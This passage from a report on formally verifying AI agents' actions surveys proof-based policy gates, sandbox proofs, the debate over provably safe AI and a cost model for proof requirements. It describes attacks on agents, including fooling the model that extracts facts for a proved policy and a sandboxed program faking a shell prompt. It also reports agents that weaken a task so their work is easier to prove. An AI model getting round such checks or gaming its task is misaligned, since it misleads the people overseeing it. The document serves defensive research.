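A loop invariant has to pass the same test on every iteration, so what models have learned about proving programs applies directly. If *T* moves an amount *x* from one account to another, it subtracts and adds the same number, so the total doesn't change. The paying account stays at zero or above only if it held at least *x* beforehand, so that becomes a precondition.

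Other users complicate this, because two transfers of €80 from an account holding €100 can each pass the check if both read the balance before either changes it. Either the proof must cover overlapping changes, as the xv6 proof does for its eight cores, or the database must behave as though the transfers ran one after the other. Many databases can do this, and they can also undo a group of changes if a later step fails. An agent can therefore try a change and undo it, as long as nothing outside the database has reacted to it.

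Many business rules concern the order of steps. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, formalise an airline's rule that an agent may cancel a reservation only after confirming that the customer hasn't flown any part of it:

for every call that cancels a reservation, an earlier call checked the same reservation and returned "not flown".

The agent first writes a plan, a small program with branches, and Dafny checks that every path through it obeys the rules. In one example, the plan looks up a booking, confirms that it is at most 24 hours old and cancels it. Dafny rejects this plan because it never checks whether the customer has flown. The agent can then repair the plan before changing anything. As stated, though, the rule would accept a check made hours earlier, even though a flight may have departed since. A stricter rule would also limit how old the check can be.

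A proof can't extend to the things outside the database that its rows stand for. A checker can establish that a refund goes to the card used for the order and that someone recorded the parcel as damaged on arrival, but not that it was damaged. Cancelling a change to the database also doesn't bring back a parcel that the warehouse has already sent.

### Sending a persuasive message

A charity's agent writes to a past donor to ask for another gift. It could prove that the donor had agreed to receive such messages, that it had sent the donor no other message that month, and that the amount it states for the last donation matches the records. These are comparisons between data fields, much like those for the files and the database.

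The charity would most like to rule out that the message manipulates or misleads the donor, but nobody has a formula for that. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that true statements and authentic photographs can mislead people when they appear out of context. The recipient can also forward a message to anyone, so the author of a proof wouldn't know whose minds to model.

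LEANGUARD's tests show that a policy check can miss attacks that make the agent write something harmful without making a forbidden tool call. In customer service and travel, these attacks succeeded in 41.0% of cases without the check and 30.2% with it.

A designer can have another model make the judgement. *Lean4Agent* (2026) does this for terms that have only an English definition, and uses ordinary scripts to check facts that Lean can't decide, such as whether a web address responds. This may work well, but that part of the system is then only as reliable as the judging model. The designer could also limit the agent to sentences that people have approved in advance. A checker can easily enforce this limit, but the agent loses most of its usefulness as a writer.

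### Proving an action, a program or a boundary

Proving each action separately makes few demands on the agent. The travel agent described at the start of this report supplies a proof for each booking in this way. The conditions must account for earlier actions, because a hundred bookings can each be within the budget but together exceed it.

A proof about the program that chooses the actions would cover every action it takes. For a simple controller, this is ordinary verified programming. Nobody can yet do anything comparable for a large language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes one possible route, using what he calls a toy example. An automated system studies a neural network that has learned to add numbers, then writes the algorithm it finds as Python code. The researchers then prove in Dafny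 that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data.

In the meantime, designers can prove things about the much smaller program that approves or rejects actions. In LEANGUARD, that program allows a call exactly when:

- at least one rule permits it;
- every requirement that applies is met;
- no prohibition applies;
- none of the facts needed for the decision is missing or malformed.

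Without the last condition, "this customer is not on the list" might wrongly count as true when a list of blocked customers fails to load. Lean checks the proof of the decision procedure once, when someone builds the policy, and after that each call needs only a quick evaluation.

A boundary limits what a program can do, whatever the program is. The xv6 proof contains a clear example, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich call the safety of arbitrary user-mode execution. User mode is the restricted state in which a processor runs ordinary programs. The theorem assumes only that the kernel has set up the processor correctly, so that the program can't reach the kernel's memory and any fault or interrupt returns control to the kernel. It assumes nothing about the program's instructions, its memory or the values it is working on.

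The proof goes through the program's execution one processor cycle at a time. Whatever the next instruction is, either the processor stays in user mode and the same restrictions still hold, or control passes to the kernel, which has its own proof. By induction, no sequence of instructions can corrupt the kernel. Working through the proof also revealed an unexpected case, an instruction that lets an ordinary program put a processor core to sleep. This is harmless because the next timer interrupt wakes the core and returns control to the kernel, but the proof had to cover it.

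Kaashoek and Zeldovich built a sandbox on this theorem. A user can run any unverified program in it, and the kernel refuses its requests to open, create or delete files or stop other programs. The program can still compute, start other programs and use files already open when it started. The proof guarantees that the kernel stays safe and that the program changes no files except those already open.

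Until the next reboot, the theorem doesn't restrict what the program writes to the console, so the program could print a fake prompt. A user might type commands into it, believing it was the real shell. This deception would break no sandbox rule, and the theorem can't prevent it, just as a policy check can't prevent a misleading message.

A boundary needs only one proof, and a cleverer program inside it doesn't make that proof harder. But a boundary is crude. The xv6 sandbox stops a program from deleting important files by refusing all deletions, so an agent inside it couldn't clear out a temporary folder either. For the agent to do useful work, someone has to decide which actions to let through, which again requires a policy for actions. Tether combines the two methods, with a sandbox around each command and a policy for what may leave it. However, Sistla and colleagues assume that the sandbox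 and the operating system underneath work correctly. A verified kernel would remove part of that assumption.

### Systems that check agents' actions

Software companies already control access with formal policies. People can write these policies in Cedar, an Amazon Web Services language for rules about who may do what to which resource. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes Cedar as formally verified, with supporting work in Lean and Rust. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use language models to translate agents' instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar rules, which a separate program then uses to decide whether to allow each action. On MedAgentBench, a medical benchmark, their rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones.

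Someone still has to compare the rules with what the organisation wanted, because greater coverage doesn't make them right. *AutoCedar* (2026) checks every candidate policy against a full list of requirements that people have reviewed. Checking only the latest correction could miss an earlier fault that the model has brought back while fixing another.

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy as a Python function, along with conditions the function must meet. The system asks the user about ambiguities, tests the function and uses the verifier Nagini to prove that it meets the conditions. When the agent later proposes an action, another language model extracts the facts the function needs from the agent's text.

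The table compares agents with and without a policy check. The VeriGuard results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, and the LEANGUARD results combine those of five small Qwen models. DTap is a benchmark of attacks on agents.

| System and test | Measure | Without the check | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGuard, Agent Security Bench | successful attacks | 51.9% | 0% |
| VeriGuard, Agent Security Bench | tasks completed under attack | 42.1% | 63.3% |
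| LEANGUARD, τ²-bench | forbidden calls carried out in 1,390 conversations | at least 33 | 0 |
| LEANGUARD, τ²-bench | tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| LEANGUARD, DTap | successful direct attacks | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| LEANGUARD, DTap | ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

LEANGUARD blocks whatever its rules forbid, so the zero counts of forbidden calls mainly confirm that the software works. A better test is whether the agents obeyed the original policy in English. A language model acting as judge flagged violations of that policy in 9.7% of conversations without the check and 6.5% with it. Some of the remaining cases involved requirements that the Lean rules left out, and others were the judge's mistakes.

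It is unclear how much the proof contributed to VeriGuard's security. When Miculicich and colleagues added the system's parts one at a time, successful attacks had already fallen to zero before the verification step. A language model that judged each action also stopped every attack, although the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. A proof could still matter for attacks that the benchmark doesn't include, but an attacker can get past a proved policy by misleading the model that extracts the facts. LEANGUARD is stronger against this attack because it takes its facts from the database and its own record of events, and never accepts text returned by a tool as evidence.

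The large loss of ordinary tasks on DTap came mostly from the permissions. Sankar and colleagues let the agents read data but not change it, so tasks that required changes failed. In the phone company's part of the test, where ordinary tasks rarely needed changes, completion stayed at about 75% while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Some calls also failed because LEANGUARD couldn't determine their effects. These included general shell commands, the kind of action that Tether first runs in a sandbox.

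A check can even help an agent complete more tasks. He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four models on 207 tasks. Agents using SOTERIA broke none of the formal rules, while the best alternative method reached 93% compliance. They also completed 1.7 times as many tasks, on average, as agents using the best alternative. When SOTERIA blocks a call, the plan shows the agent another way to proceed. Some of the gain may come from planning itself, which earlier studies had also found useful. If Dafny can't prove the whole plan within the allowed number of attempts, the agent goes ahead with a partly proved plan, and a monitor checks each call as the agent makes it.

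### The dispute over the physical world

These systems mostly deal with software and records. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed going much further in *Provably safe systems* (2023). One of their examples is a machine for making DNA that comes with a proof that it can't produce anything dangerous. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a formal model of the relevant part of the world with a precise safety condition. Their version of the guarantee, which Dickson quotes, is that the risk from a given DNA sequence stays below a cautiously chosen bound.

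The best argument for demanding proofs is that a capable AI may act as an adversary. Engineers can rely on an estimated failure rate for a bridge because storms aren't aimed at its weakest bolt. An AI or a criminal might search for the case that the tests missed, and a proof covers that case too if the model it is based on is right. Tegmark concludes in *Provably Safe AI* that governments should ban artificial general intelligence unless its makers can give at least a quantitative bound on its risks, much as they ban the sale of drugs that lack such a bound.

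Dickson replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Engineers verified the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk.

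The gap is far wider in biology. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. Dickson argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effects on people would require simulating the whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. Someone would also have to measure the body's starting state, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* thinks such proposals would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker favours verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

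A reply posted under Dickson's essay objects that the proposals call for a narrower proof. A DNA machine could come with a proof that it never makes certain known pathogens, which wouldn't require simulating a body. For instance, its software might refuse any order that shares a stretch of 50 letters with a sequence on a list. Proving that the software does this is an ordinary program verification task.

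Like Tether's assumption about files, this kind of rule replaces a question that nobody can answer with a simpler and stricter one, so it rejects some harmless orders. It would still miss a new pathogen that resembles nothing on the list, and a customer might order a dangerous sequence in short pieces and join them later. Shortening the stretch to 20 letters would catch more of these orders but also block more legitimate research. The method is useful when people can write a simple rule that covers the harm without blocking too much else, which seems feasible for known pathogens and very difficult for misleading messages.

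Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a machine is the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and an inspector may not be able to examine every transistor. Advocates suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys. That would make tampering harder, but the sensors are physical devices too, so someone has to trust that they match their own description. The tests on xv6's hardware model, a more modest remedy, can reveal a mismatch but can't prove that there isn't one.

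Verified code shows that advocates were right to expect machines to do most of the work of finding proofs. Dickson agreed that AI would help with proofs but thought the main difficulty lay in models and specifications, and the agents that verified xv6 did struggle most with specifications. Dickson also predicted that major help with the threats people worry about most would come only with superintelligence, if at all. For actions on software, useful help has come sooner, since language models drafted the rules in LEANGUARD and SOTERIA and people then corrected them. Verified code offers no such evidence about biology or persuasion, because a model can become excellent at proving theorems without anyone learning how a new virus spreads or how a reader will take a message.

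## Estimating what a proof requirement would cost an agent

Suppose an agent is about to take an action worth *v*, such as booking a hotel for a family. If it must first prove the booking acceptable, it finds a proof with probability *p*, and the search costs *k* whether or not it succeeds. Without a proof, the agent takes a fallback action worth *f*, perhaps sending the family a list of hotels. On average, the proof-gated agent gets

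*pv* + (1 − *p*)*f* − *k*.

An ungated agent always goes ahead. It gets *v* − *h*, where *h* is the expected harm, meaning the chance that something goes wrong multiplied by the damage. If proved actions and fallback actions do no harm, the gate is worth having when

*h* > (1 − *p*)(*v* − *f*) + *k*.

The first term on the right is the value lost when the agent finds no proof, and the second is the effort spent looking for one.

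### A worked example

The values of *v*, *f*, *p* and *k* below are illustrative unless a study supplies them. With *v* = 10, *f* = 2, *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.5, the gated agent gets 8 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 7.9, so the gate is worthwhile if the ungated agent's expected harm is above 2.1. If a better prover raises *p* to 0.96, this threshold falls to 0.82, and searching accounts for more than half of it.

Some of the actions without a proof will be ones the agent should never take. The formula already accounts for them, because its right side includes their lost value and *h* includes the harm they would have done. So *p* is the share of all proposed actions that the agent can prove acceptable, where the total includes bad actions, for which no proof should exist.

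This comparison applies a general principle from *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), that a designer should stop an agent, restrict it or make it ask a question when the expected advantage of doing so exceeds the cost. Chow's rule, an older rule for when a system should decline to answer, is the special case in which declining is the only alternative to answering and has a fixed payoff, like *f* here.

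The threshold rises if accepted actions can still do harm. Suppose the specification misses something, so that accepted actions still carry half of their expected harm. The gate then removes all the expected harm from the 20% of actions it stops and half from the other 80%. That is 60% of the total, so the threshold rises from 2.1 to 2.1 / 0.6 = 3.5.

How much harm remains in practice depends heavily on who writes the specification. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 real problems from large Python projects. It resolved 85.0% of them without a formal specification and 95.1% with a correct one, so about a third of the failures remained. When the agent had to write its own specification and verify against it, it did no better than without one. These figures are for finished patches, so they are only a rough guide to the harm left in accepted actions.

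In the worst case, the proofs are vacuous and proved actions are as dangerous as unproved ones. As with verified programs that fail as often as unverified ones, no level of harm then justifies requiring proofs, because always acting without a proof or always taking the fallback would be better.

### Valuable actions that are hard to prove

The example treats all actions alike. Suppose instead that 90% of the agent's actions are routine, worth 5 each, and it can prove 85% of them. The other 10% are worth 55 each, and it can prove only 35%. The average value is still 10 and the average *p* is still 0.8, but the gated agent now gets

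0.9 × 0.85 × 5 + 0.1 × 0.35 × 55 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.5 = 5.65.

The threshold has more than doubled, from 2.1 to 4.35. Nearly 90% of the value lost to missing proofs comes from the valuable tenth of the actions. In general, the simple formula understates the value lost to a gate by the negative of the covariance of *p* and *v*, which is 2.25 here. Measuring only the average success rate does not reveal this difference.

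A designer can apply the formula separately to each kind of action. For the routine actions, the gate is worthwhile when the expected harm is above 0.95. For the valuable ones, with a fallback still worth only 2, it is worthwhile above about 35. A valuable action with an expected harm of 5 should therefore go ahead without a proof, while a routine one with an expected harm of 2 should need one. A rule that demanded proofs for the riskiest actions first would reverse that priority. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* makes the more general point that a threshold on risk alone is optimal only if the advantage of intervening always rises with the risk.

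No study seems to have measured how the value of an action relates to the chance of proving it. The nearest evidence is about how difficulty affects proving. In the VeriContest experiments by Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote working programs for at least 95.8% of the problems at every difficulty level, but its one-attempt success rate for proofs fell on harder problems. The rate fell from 16.7% on easy LeetCode problems to 6.6% on hard ones, and from 30.4% at the lowest Codeforces ratings to 3.7% at the highest. Yang and colleagues found that models also succeeded less often on larger tasks, with correlations between −0.27 and −0.50.

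Stronger models have weakened this pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 later proved every VeriContest theorem that Serbanuta and colleagues gave it, and difficulty mainly raised the cost of the proofs. A better prover can therefore raise a low *p* in exchange for a higher *k*, which is usually worthwhile when the action is valuable.

Proofs also aren't necessarily harder for actions of higher value. Proving that a payment is within a limit is no harder for €50,000 than for €50. Difficulty is more likely to come from unusual actions that the policy's author didn't foresee. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that generates a policy for each task before the agent starts. Because the generator can't see the data the agent will encounter, it sometimes assumes the wrong workflow or leaves out a tool the agent needs to read information. On a benchmark of 20 tasks, the policies caused at most two additional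 failures.

A fixed gate can also reduce a capable agent's task completion more than a weak one's. In Sankar and colleagues' attack tests of LEANGUARD, where agents could read data but not change it, the smallest model completed 20.2% of ordinary tasks without the gate and 10.3% with it. For the largest model, the rate fell from 74.9% to 18.1%. The smallest model's rate fell less because it would have failed most of the tasks anyway. If agents improve but the range of actions they can get approved stays the same, the gate will block more tasks that they could otherwise complete.

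### Where to get *p* and *k*

The right *p* is the share of the agent's own proposed actions that it can prove before they go out of date. Published success rates with repair are the closest substitute, but they are poor estimates because benchmarks consist almost entirely of statements that someone has already proved. Xie and colleagues screened 3,654 problems to get their 1,006, and the first round reduced the share of hard LeetCode problems from 23.7% to 16.3%. Of the problems that nobody could verify in the time allowed, 45% called for a proof that an answer was the best possible one. An agent that had to prove it had found the cheapest route to Lisbon would need the same kind of proof.

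Benchmarks can also underestimate *p*. A model in a benchmark must prove the statement it receives, whereas an agent can drop one hotel and try another. It is also often easier to prove that a single action is acceptable than to prove that a program is correct.

The agent must also find a proof within a time limit. In the design by Ciliberto and colleagues, each proof starts from a recorded view of the situation and must cover anything that could change over a stated number of later steps. If the search takes longer than that, the proof expires. The agent can ask for a longer window, but it must then prove that the action stays acceptable through more possible changes. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 took an average of 15.3 minutes per task, which is acceptable for a function in an operating system but too slow for booking the last seat on a flight.

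A job usually takes several actions. If each of ten necessary actions has an independent 96% chance of getting a proof, the agent completes all ten 66% of the time. At 80%, it completes them 11% of the time. An agent that can find another route after a refusal would finish the job more often than these figures suggest.

*k* should include the average amount spent per proposed action, counting failures. That average was about a dollar for many small programs in 2026, and $13.65 per task for Opus 4.5 on functions from real systems. *k* should also include a share of the fixed costs. If writing, proving and reviewing a policy costs $50,000, that adds 5 cents per action over a million actions, but $50 over a thousand. Maintenance can also take a lot of work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites one new feature of the seL4 kernel that took about a person-year to re-verify by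 hand, although the agents that maintained the xv6 proofs were far quicker.

A company that already runs an agent can get better estimates from its logs. *agent-risk* (2026) presents a method that restarts the agent from the points where a proposed gate would have refused a call, and records what the agent does next. The predicted chances of harm were within 0.015 of those in live tests, and the reruns needed 15% as many agent calls as testing both proposed gates live. After a refusal, the agent may find a different way to do damage. If the evaluators had assumed that every refusal ended the attempt, they would have approved a gate that failed in live use.

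The LEANGUARD results allow a rough estimate, ignoring the time the gate takes. Without the gate, 28 of 1,390 customer-service conversations (2%) included a forbidden call that changed something. With the gate, agents completed 1.8 percentage points fewer tasks. The gate is therefore worth using if such a conversation does more harm, on average, than losing about 0.9 completed tasks. For a phone company that wants to avoid refunding the wrong customer, the harm seems well above that level. The true loss of completed tasks may be smaller, since Sankar and colleagues could not distinguish the 1.8-point drop from chance.

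The read-only version is harder to justify. It cut the success rate of direct attacks by 52 percentage points, but it also cut the completion rate of ordinary tasks by 40.6 points. If one session in a hundred is an attack, the gate is worthwhile only if a successful attack does at least as much harm as 77 completed tasks do good. In the phone company's part of that test, the gate barely affected ordinary tasks, so almost any harm from attacks would justify it.

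### Making the gate cost less

The table starts from the first example and changes one feature of the design at a time.

| Design | Change | Gate pays above an expected harm of |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2.1 |
| Stronger prover | *p* = 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Better fallback | *f* = 8 | 0.9 |
| Cheaper search | *k* = 0.1 | 1.7 |
| More easily proved actions | *p* = 0.96, but each action is worth 9.5 | 1.3 |
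| Weaker property | *p* = 0.96, but accepted actions keep half their harm | 1.6 |

**A weaker property** is easier to prove. *QED at Large* (2020) reports studies of seL4 in which proof length grew with the square of statement length, and people's effort grew in proportion to proof length. On that pattern, a statement half as long would take a quarter of the work. People wrote those proofs, and AI-written proofs vary too much in length to assume they follow the same pattern. If the conditions are simple enough, no search for a proof is needed. According to *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Lean's kernel needs only calculation to settle conditions like the earlier ones for deleting a file.

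In the table, the weaker property makes the gate worthwhile at a lower level of harm than the original does. But once the expected harm passes about 2.7, the original is better because it removes all the harm from the actions it accepts.

A property can also be too crude. *Sapien* compares its detailed policies with simple lists of permitted tools. A list that permits an agent to send email permits any email to anyone, so the generator often left email off the list. The detailed policies could allow some emails and forbid others, and agents completed more tasks with them in most tests.

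**More attempts** raise *p*, with diminishing returns. GPT-5.5's proof rate on VeriContest rose by 7 percentage points with the second round of repair and by 1.5 with the tenth. When a proof gains the agent 8 units over the fallback, the second round is worth running if it costs less than about 0.65 units, and the tenth if it costs less than about 0.23. For an action worth 55 units, the tenth round would be worth up to 1.5. An agent should therefore search longer for a proof when more is at stake. *WybeCoder* (2026) found that on two Lean benchmarks, extra model calls soon brought the share of programs passing tests close to 100%, while the share with proofs rose much more slowly.

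A better fallback for actions without a proof can help as much as a better prover. In the example with valuable actions, suppose the agent refers any valuable action without a proof to a person who judges correctly and whose time is worth 5 units. This recovers nearly all the lost value and lowers the threshold from 4.35 to about 1.2. Trying for a proof first also uses fewer units than sending every valuable action to the person, at 3.75 per action instead of 5.

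*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple conceptual model, not estimated from data, of how many of an agent's actions people should review. It assumes that unreviewed errors lead to further errors, so the harm per action rises as the agent does more on its own. Under this model, people should review about a fifth of the actions if the expected harm is a third of the cost of a review, and almost all of them if it is four-fifths of the cost. A proof requirement adds a way to choose which actions to review, since those without proofs most need a person's attention.

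Agents clearly wasted less effort when LEANGUARD explained why it had blocked a call. When it named the broken rule and gave a hint, instead of saying only that the call had not gone through, agents made 719 blocked calls rather than 983, and more often met the missing requirement and got the action approved. They also completed 70.9% of their tasks, compared with 68.9% without the explanation, but this difference could be due to chance, and the largest model did worse with the hints.

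**Reusing proofs** lowers *k* and raises *p*. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest proving once that a payment tool never charges more than a stated maximum, then citing that lemma whenever an agent must show that a payment fits the budget. Experiments on programs suggest that this could save a lot. On the 460 tasks by Yang and colleagues whose human proofs used lemmas, Opus 4.5 succeeded 92% of the time with the lemma statements and 87% without them. Without them, it spent $52 per task, about four times its average over the full benchmark, though part of the gap is because the full benchmark includes easier tasks. On the hardest project, when it wasn't given the lemmas, it proved 41% of the tasks, at $96 each.

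**Proposals that are easier to prove** can be worth choosing even if they are slightly less valuable. In the first example, an agent that raised *p* to 0.96 by choosing simpler actions would benefit as long as those actions were worth at least 8.7 instead of 10. In the interviews for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), several verification practitioners described doing something similar by rephrasing code or specifications to suit the verifier. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) requires an agent to state each action in a strict format that a solver can check, which rules out vague requests.

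An agent may give up too much to make its work easier to prove. Some models that Zhao and colleagues tested produced a verified version of union-find, a method for keeping track of groups, without the shortcut that makes it fast. The result was correct and easier to prove, but it was not the algorithm the task asked for. Similarly, an agent that booked only hotels with simple cancellation terms would appear to have an excellent success rate.

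### Competing with agents that need no proof

So far, the estimate has counted time only through *k*, but an agent with more work waiting also loses the work it could have done while searching for a proof. *NOMOS* (2026) found that simulations took 74% longer on average when a language model reviewed the conversation before every change to an airline's data, while rules prepared in advance gave a verdict in microseconds.

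If each action takes a minute and the search for a proof causes the same 74% delay, the gated agent earns 7.9 units in 1.74 minutes, or about 4.5 per minute. The gate is then worth using only if the expected harm exceeds about 5.5 units, instead of 2.1. If only the first agent to act gets anything, as with the last seat on a flight, even a short delay can eliminate the action's entire value. Gated agents in such markets will need to do most of the proving beforehand.

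A competitor may also drop the gate because other people bear some of the harm. Suppose the expected harm is 5 and the company that runs the agent pays for 40% of it. The gated agent is worth 7.9 and the ungated one 5 when everyone's losses are counted. But the company's share of the harm is only 2, so the ungated agent is worth 8 to the company and the gated one 7.9. Competition then gives it a reason to remove a gate that is beneficial overall. Making the company liable for all the damage would reverse its choice.

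Proofs sometimes make an agent faster. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how AI agents repeatedly rewrote the compression library lean-zip to speed it up, while Lean rechecked after each change that decompressing a file always restores the original. The agents could try risky optimisations without a person inspecting each one, though an agent sending payments can't experiment in this way. In one test, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds and a Rust library took 5.77, but other libraries were faster than both.

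A gated agent can also get work that nobody would give an ungated one. In the travel contract of Ciliberto and colleagues, the proof-checking system holds a family's passport and a €300 fee. The agency's agent can send the passport only to the consulate, and it collects the fee by proving that the trip is booked and the visa granted. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back. The family can therefore hire an agent it has no reason to trust. If such work were worth 15 units per action instead of 10, the gated agent in the first example would get 11.9. That is more than an ungated agent would get from ordinary work, even if it never did any harm.
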